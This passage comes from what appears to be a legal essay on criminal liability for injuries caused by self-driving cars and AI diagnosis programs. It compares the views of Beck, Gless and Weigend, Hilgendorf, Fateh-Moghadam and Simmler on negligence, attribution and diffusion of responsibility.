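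Suppose that P and H tested the taxi properly, but a month before the accident another customer reported that the same model had failed to notice a white van. Somebody at H then had to investigate. If the responsible manager ignored the report, that manager may be liable for B's injury even though the sale was lawful. The offence could even be intentional if the manager knew of the danger. P may have a good defence, perhaps because P had left the project long before.

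It is less clear when a warning is no longer enough. In 2014 Gless and Weigend argued that a manufacturer must stop selling a car, and if necessary recall it, unless the car behaves harmfully only in very rare situations or after gross misuse. Two years later Gless and colleagues sounded stricter. They wrote that a new car must come off the market if it malfunctions in isolated cases for unknown reasons and the producer can neither attribute the problem to handling or outside interference nor solve it by reprogramming. This is hard to reconcile with their view, in the same article, that society should accept rare and unexpected failures. Perhaps they would distinguish between a car that stops for no reason and one that drives into people, but they do not say so.

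### Is the injury still the manufacturer's doing?

Even a careless manufacturer is liable only if the harm counts as its doing. To an observer, a car that suddenly swerves onto the pavement may seem to have made its own decision. One could try to treat the car like the guest who throws the flower box at an enemy, so that the injury would no longer count as the manufacturer's doing.

Gless and Weigend hold the operator liable, because today's machines do not form a will of their own. They would do so even if later machines did, for as long as nobody can punish those machines. Otherwise neither human nor machine would be held responsible, and even the gravest injury would go unpunished. In the 2016 article, they and Silverman add that the swerve may look like the car's own decision but come from careless programming. They also fear that the public would lose confidence in robots if nobody were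 held responsible for the harm robots cause.

The point about appearances is sound, but it only helps when somebody did make a mistake. The argument from the gap is weaker by itself, because the fact that a machine cannot be punished does not show that a human should be. Gless and Weigend do not rely on it alone, however. They hold operators liable only if they were careless themselves, so a careful programmer is not held liable in the car's place.

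They make an exception for ordinary risks of life, and think that some machines may become as normal a risk as a branch falling in a stormy wood. In 2014 they thought that search engines and online shops had already reached this point for the usual dangers to privacy, but that cars had not. Once driverless cars are an everyday sight, their operators would be liable only for avoidable errors in construction or programming, and no longer for every malfunction that was foreseeable in general terms.

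The relaxed standard may change less than it seems to, because operators who have avoided every avoidable error have usually taken the required care and would not be negligent anyway. The comparison with the branch also favors manufacturers a little too much, because a self-driving car, unlike a storm, is designed and sold for profit. B's injury should not count as bad luck merely because people have got used to such taxis.

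Beck sees the main difficulty of attribution in the position of the human who works with the machine. She considers it hardly a new problem that many people build a self-driving car, since the same is true of other products. She still expressly includes programmers and producers among those a court might hold responsible.

### Hilgendorf's proposed offence

Suppose a court finds that P's team used too few pictures of lorries in the sun. The prosecutor still has to prove that B would have escaped injury if the team had used enough. One could retrain the program and replay the scene in a simulation. Yuan thinks simulations could make this proof easier, but Fateh-Moghadam suspects this is too optimistic, since it remains largely unclear how such systems reach their results.

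According to Fateh-Moghadam, Hilgendorf has proposed dealing with this difficulty by creating a new offence of putting dangerous products on the market without adequate safeguards. Manufacturers would be punished only if someone was hurt, but the prosecutor would no longer have to prove that proper safeguards would have prevented the harm. This is tougher on manufacturers than one might expect, given his research centre's ties to car companies.

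The proposal would matter most where a system does harm while working as designed. Suppose a stroke leaves a driver unconscious, and a lane-keeping system holds the car on the road when it would otherwise have rolled into a field. In the next village the car runs over a pedestrian. The same system keeps many tired drivers from leaving the road, which is a reason to permit it. Under the present law, a prosecutor would have to show that the manufacturer should have added a device to detect unconscious drivers, and that the device would have stopped the car in time. Under Hilgendorf's proposal, the prosecutor would only have to show that the manufacturer should have added the device.

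Fateh-Moghadam objects that this stretches negligence too far. He argues that prosecutors often have the same trouble proving their case against doctors, and nobody regards the resulting acquittals as an intolerable gap. He would use special offences only in particular fields, for example to ban certain dangerous systems or to require a licence for care robots. He also rejects criminal liability without a breach of duty, because people who do what the law allows have not disappointed any legal expectation. His comparison with doctors is convincing as long as such cases remain exceptional. If hardly anyone can prove what a careful programmer would have prevented, courts will rarely be able to enforce the duty of care.

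### Who should set the limits?

Gless and Weigend consider two ways to write their relaxed standard into law. Parliament could adopt a general clause, for instance one that permits a "development risk" or justifies the "socially adequate" use of intelligent agents. Courts would then have to work out what the clause means. They prefer the more laborious option, in which statutes or regulations set the permitted risk for each type of machine and each use. People would know better what the law demands of them, and the decision would have democratic legitimacy. This would also answer much of Beck's complaint about company standards.

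In 2019 Fateh-Moghadam found hardly any binding standards for the development of AI beyond sections 1a and 1b of the German Road Traffic Act, which cover highly and fully automated driving. In 2021 Germany passed a further law that allows driverless vehicles in approved areas. Such approval settles where society is willing to have these cars at all, which is part of what Gless and Weigend wanted, but not whether P should have tested the sensors on a white tarpaulin in the sun. The taxi in Beck's example had also passed its official check, and she still treats negligence as an open question.

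## Does the user answer for the machine's mistake? The case of the diagnosis program

In *Intelligent Agents and the Law*, the slides of a 2018 lecture, Beck describes a radiologist who uses a program that suggests diagnoses based on large amounts of data. She chooses a suggestion that is wrong, so the patient gets the wrong therapy and suffers bodily harm. The program had not suggested the right diagnosis because its data on that diagnosis were biased and mostly wrong, and nobody can find out afterwards why. Without the program, the radiologist might have found the right diagnosis, which is part of her everyday practice, but she did not think of it because it was not among the suggestions.

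The charge would be negligent injury, as in the taxi case. The radiologist is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve or supervise what a machine decides. In her slides, Beck asks whether society should make this person a scapegoat. She does not solve the case there, but her 2020 article contains a rule that one can apply to it.

The radiologist may not be able to avoid the problem by switching the program off. Beck points out that doctors owe a high standard of care because so much is at stake for the patient, and asks whether they may sometimes have to use such programs. If so, a doctor could be careless either for ignoring the program or for following it.

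### When the harm is not the user's doing

For some users, the question of attribution does not arise. Beck argues that a man asleep in a car that has taken over all the driving is not driving, so there is no act to punish. He could be liable only for failing to step in, and only if he had a duty to do so. The radiologist did act, since she chose the diagnosis that led to the therapy. The difficult step in her case is objective attribution, the test of whether the harm counts as her doing.

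Beck accepts that a machine may not "decide" in the classical sense. It still becomes an important part of its user's decision, because it removes some options in advance and its suggestions bias the user towards the rest. When the two contributions are this closely interwoven, she finds it hard to justify attributing the result to the user, even if the user has the last word. As a general rule, she holds that the higher the psychological and physical barrier to deciding against the machine, the sooner a court should deny attribution. A user who keeps meaningful control remains responsible, but Beck thinks this is rare. In most cases, she writes, the harm is "primär das Werk der Maschine", roughly "primarily the machine's doing".

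Her main reason is that people use these systems to make up for their own weaknesses, such as too little information or slow decisions. Once society accepts this, perhaps because the machine makes fewer mistakes, it makes little sense to hold the user liable for every remaining mistake, because the user would then have to check everything and would gain no relief.

This argument is stronger for cars than for diagnosis programs. A self-driving car is of little use to a passenger who has to watch the road constantly. A diagnosis program would be less convenient if the radiologist had to examine every image as thoroughly as before, but it could still be useful because it might point to a tumour that she had missed.

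A prosecutor could also blame users for an earlier decision. Under German law, taking on a task one cannot manage is a form of negligence (*Übernahmefahrlässigkeit*), for example when a surgeon begins an operation beyond her skill. Beck mentions it in a footnote and does not want it to make users liable for every wrong decision. It would still be fair to apply it to a radiologist who knew the program was unreliable for certain diseases and relied on it anyway.

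Beck's other reason is that some humans in the loop have only a symbolic function. She reports, without giving a source, that Facebook employees had three seconds to decide whether a post was hate speech and saw only the post without its context. She also cites a 2017 newspaper article according to which drivers who merely supervise a largely self-driving car need between 6 and 26 seconds to take over in an emergency. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 170 to 720 metres in that time. Both figures reflect the technology and working conditions of their day, and newer cars may give earlier warnings. But the problem does not depend on the exact figures, because people find it harder to concentrate when they have been passive for a long time. A duty to watch constantly would therefore demand something that they do badly.

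The worry is still current. The Swiss article *Fahrzeugautomatisierungsstufe 3* (2025) discusses whether drivers fall into a criminal-law trap when they switch on motorway systems whose makers promise them time for other activities. In its view, an accident should not automatically make the driver punishable. Beck finds it even more absurd to make users supervise technology that exists to prevent offences, such as a car that stops its driver from running a red light.

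The radiologist is in a better position than the moderator or the driver. Beck does not say that the radiologist was in a hurry, and nothing seems to have stopped her from entering a different diagnosis. Beck's rule also fits her rather badly, because it deals with the difficulty of deciding against a machine, and she never considered doing so because the right diagnosis did not occur to her. She could argue that the list had narrowed her attention. A prosecutor would reply that she did not need a program to remind her of something she saw every day. On the facts Beck gives, a court could decide either way.

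A few more facts would settle the case. Suppose the clinic allows two minutes for each image and requires a written justification whenever a doctor departs from the program's list. The barrier to departing from it would then be high, and a court that followed Beck should not attribute the harm to the radiologist. If she instead had plenty of time and accepted the first suggestion without looking at the image, she had control and the harm would be attributable to her. Beck proposes examining different forms of cooperation in this way to find out where control ends, and says that lawyers can draw on empirical research about the barrier. Until someone does this, judges can apply Beck's rule but won't know how high the barrier must be to rule out attribution.

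Beck considers the same circumstances again under culpability. Little time, a high barrier or suggestions the user cannot understand may exclude culpability or reduce it considerably. If attribution fails, the radiologist has not committed the offence at all, while reduced culpability would only get her a milder sentence. Since courts check attribution first, a very high barrier would end the case there, but a moderate one could still count in her favour when they assess culpability.

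### Diffusion of responsibility

Diffusion of responsibility can occur without a learning machine. In the other example in Beck's article, a man posts a bare-chested picture of himself on Instagram. Countless users mock and insult him, and he suffers badly because so many people attack him at once. The users think they only wrote what everybody else was writing. Beck still holds them responsible in principle. Their situation can at most affect the sentence, and even then a court must weigh it against the lasting public injury to the victim.

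Beck writes that with learning systems, a prosecutor can seldom prove a specific breach of care, attribution is often doubtful, and the person's culpability is frequently questionable. In the diagnosis case, some people supplied the data, others built the program, the clinic introduced it, and the radiologist relied on it. Because nobody can find out how the data became biased, the people who supplied it will probably escape conviction. The radiologist is a convenient scapegoat because her contribution is the easiest to see.

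Gless and Weigend also speak of diffusion, but they call it normatively unacceptable and therefore do not let operators plead that the machine was unpredictable. They argue from the result they want to avoid back to the rule, whereas Beck applies the rules first and then considers what to do if nobody is liable. She too thinks that a lack of convictions can unsettle society, but she does not conclude from this that the user must be guilty.

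The two positions are closer than this makes them sound. Gless and Weigend write about operators of every kind, and their examples of negligence mostly concern people who build, program or sell machines. They include only "responsible" users, a term they do not explain. Beck's doubts about attribution mainly concern the person who works with the machine, and she does not exempt programmers or producers. In the radiologist's case, Gless, Weigend and Beck would all want to know whether the people who built the program had checked the data.

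Gless and Weigend do not demand a conviction for every injury either. If society accepts the danger that remains in a useful machine, they would treat the people it injures as victims of non-human behaviour.

The main remaining difference is whether the machine's influence can free a careless user from liability. Suppose the radiologist, under the clinic's strict rules, had two minutes for the image and looked at it for only twenty seconds. On Gless and Weigend's view, the program has no will of its own and cannot break the link between her carelessness and the injury. If she counts as a responsible user, she is probably liable. Beck could still decline to attribute the injury to her because the clinic had made it so hard to depart from the list. This difference would disappear if a "responsible" user simply meant one with real control over the machine.

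Gless has since written about medicine herself. She mentions the possibilities of AI in cancer screening, but expects AI to call into question how the law has assigned responsibility so far and the trust that goes with it (Gless 2024).

### Does diffusion really occur?

Some scholars doubt that responsibility diffuses in this way. Spilgies names Ziemann, Lohmann, Schäfer and Wohlers, and criticizes Quarck, who wants to close the supposed gap by punishing the machine, for not discussing their doubts. The objection arose early in the debate, since Ziemann's contribution appeared in 2013, a year before Gless and Weigend's article.

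Wohlers wrote his contribution for a 2024 volume on the principle of culpability that he edited with Kurt Seelmann. *Wolfgang Wohlers/Kurt Seelmann (Hrsg.): Schuldgrundsatz* (Schiemann 2025), a review of that volume, remarks that debates about culpability keep returning, lately because of brain research, corporate crime and AI, and that it is always a question how much they add. One can also ask how much the idea of diffusion of responsibility adds, since courts have long dealt with products that many people made together.

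There are good grounds for doubting that criminal responsibility diffuses here, whether or not somebody made a mistake. If one of the people involved was careless, that person is liable under the ordinary rules. Prosecutors may be unable to prove the carelessness, but they face that problem in other trials too. If everybody took due care, there was no criminal responsibility to diffuse. Under Schäfer's standard of care, nobody is negligent if extensive tests show that the system makes no more mistakes than humans or the technical alternatives, and its developers have taken all reasonable measures to reduce the risk. An acquittal would then be correct, even if the patient was badly hurt.

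The radiologist's case is harder for the doubters, because something did go wrong with the data and nobody can trace it. They can reply that unsolved cases exist everywhere. But if learning systems regularly make mistakes impossible to trace, the law will have less and less effect on the people who make them. The dispute depends on how often a mistake can be proved. Beck says this will remain the exception, but she gives no figures. Spilgies similarly criticizes Quarck for never asking how often such cases arise in practice.

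### Simmler on humans and machines acting together

Simmler's 2025 book is titled *Strafrechtliche Verantwortung beim Zusammenwirken von Mensch und Maschine* ("criminal responsibility when human and machine act together"). If Spilgies classifies the book correctly, it holds that a machine cannot take over part of the guilt even when it does part of the work.

In her work on this cooperation, Simmler distinguishes automation from technical autonomy. Automation is the extent to which a machine takes over a task from a human. Technical autonomy is the extent to which a machine adapts and learns, so that even its developers can no longer fully predict it. A machine can have much of one and little of the other. An autopilot that follows fixed rules but leaves the driver no chance to intervene is highly automated, although it learns nothing. The radiologist's program may have learned a great deal,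 but its degree of automation is low because it only makes suggestions.

Beck's article mostly treats automation and technical autonomy together, but her rule is clearer if they are kept apart. The barrier a user faces depends mainly on automation. The driver cannot stop the autopilot even if its program is simple, whereas the radiologist can overrule the diagnosis program even if she cannot understand its reasoning. Technical autonomy matters more for the manufacturer, who may be unable to foresee what the machine will do. It affects the user when she has to judge whether to trust a suggestion. Because the radiologist was free to decide otherwise, her best argument is that she could not see how poor the data were.

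### Beck's remedies

Beck first looks for help outside criminal law. Public law can set conditions for developing and using a program. She would leave insurance or collective liability to civil law, and either could compensate the patient even if nobody finds out who spoiled the data.

Public law already covers such programs. According to *Digitalization and artificial intelligence in intensive care and emergency medicine*, a position paper by the German Society for Internal Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine, AI systems that support diagnosis count as medical devices under EU law and also fall under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Civil liability has proved more difficult. In *Abschlussbericht*, the final report of a research project on AI in medicine, Hähnel and Beier call the February 2025 withdrawal of the planned EU directive on AI liability especially problematic because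 it leaves open who is responsible and how to trace a mistake.

Even if these remedies worked perfectly, Beck would not want criminal law to withdraw completely. She regards a criminal conviction as an especially strong way for society to communicate its norms, and thinks other fields of law cannot do this comparably well. If criminal law withdrew, society would need another way to communicate them, but Beck does not say what it might be. Spilgies mentions restorative procedures as an alternative to punishment. The clinic and the manufacturer could, for example, explain to the patient what went wrong and take responsibility for it.

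Beck's warning is hard to reconcile with her defence of users. There may be a real need for public condemnation, but a conviction can only confirm a norm if the defendant broke it. If the radiologist had no real control, other doctors would conclude from her conviction that they are guilty whatever they do.

Beck therefore considers changing criminal law. Liability could depend less on a specific act and more on having brought about a certain situation, or on a person's interests or position of power. The prosecutor could then charge the clinic manager who introduced the two-minute limit, even if nobody could prove how it affected this diagnosis. Hilgendorf's proposed offence for dangerous products takes a similar approach. Beck leaves such a reform to parliament and is not sure it is possible. Her caution is justified, because a person can hold a powerful position without having done anything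 wrong, and punishing that person would be hard to reconcile with her defence of individual responsibility.

### Beck's work since 2021

Beck has continued to work on the subject. The title of her 2023 article on diffusion refers to individual legal responsibility, whereas the 2020 title referred to criminal responsibility. She and Hilgendorf also still edit their book series, now called "Robotik, Künstliche Intelligenz und Recht". Younger authors in the series are still working on the same question, as in its 38th volume, Kızılırmak's *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*.

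Her most relevant later text for the radiologist is the chapter *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making* (2024). In it, Beck, Gerndt and colleagues argue that doctors may need to be responsible, and to feel responsible, if medicine is to keep up its standards. But they also argue that holding a doctor responsible is no solution if the doctor does not fully understand how the program arrives at its suggestions or how good its training data were. They therefore want to organize how doctor and program work together so that holding the doctor responsible becomes acceptable. This approach starts before anyone is hurt, whereas in 2020 Beck mainly discussed when a court should excuse the user.

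A clinic could have the radiologist write down her own diagnosis before she sees the program's list. In Beck's example this would probably have helped, because the right diagnosis was one the radiologist knew well. Information about the training data would have helped less, unless someone had already noticed that the data were biased. But the extra step takes time, and doctors who have to do the whole work themselves in every case lose much of the relief that Beck wanted to protect in 2020. A clinic might also formally require the step but keep the two-minute limit. A court would then have to look at how the doctors actually worked, because signing a form would not have given them control.
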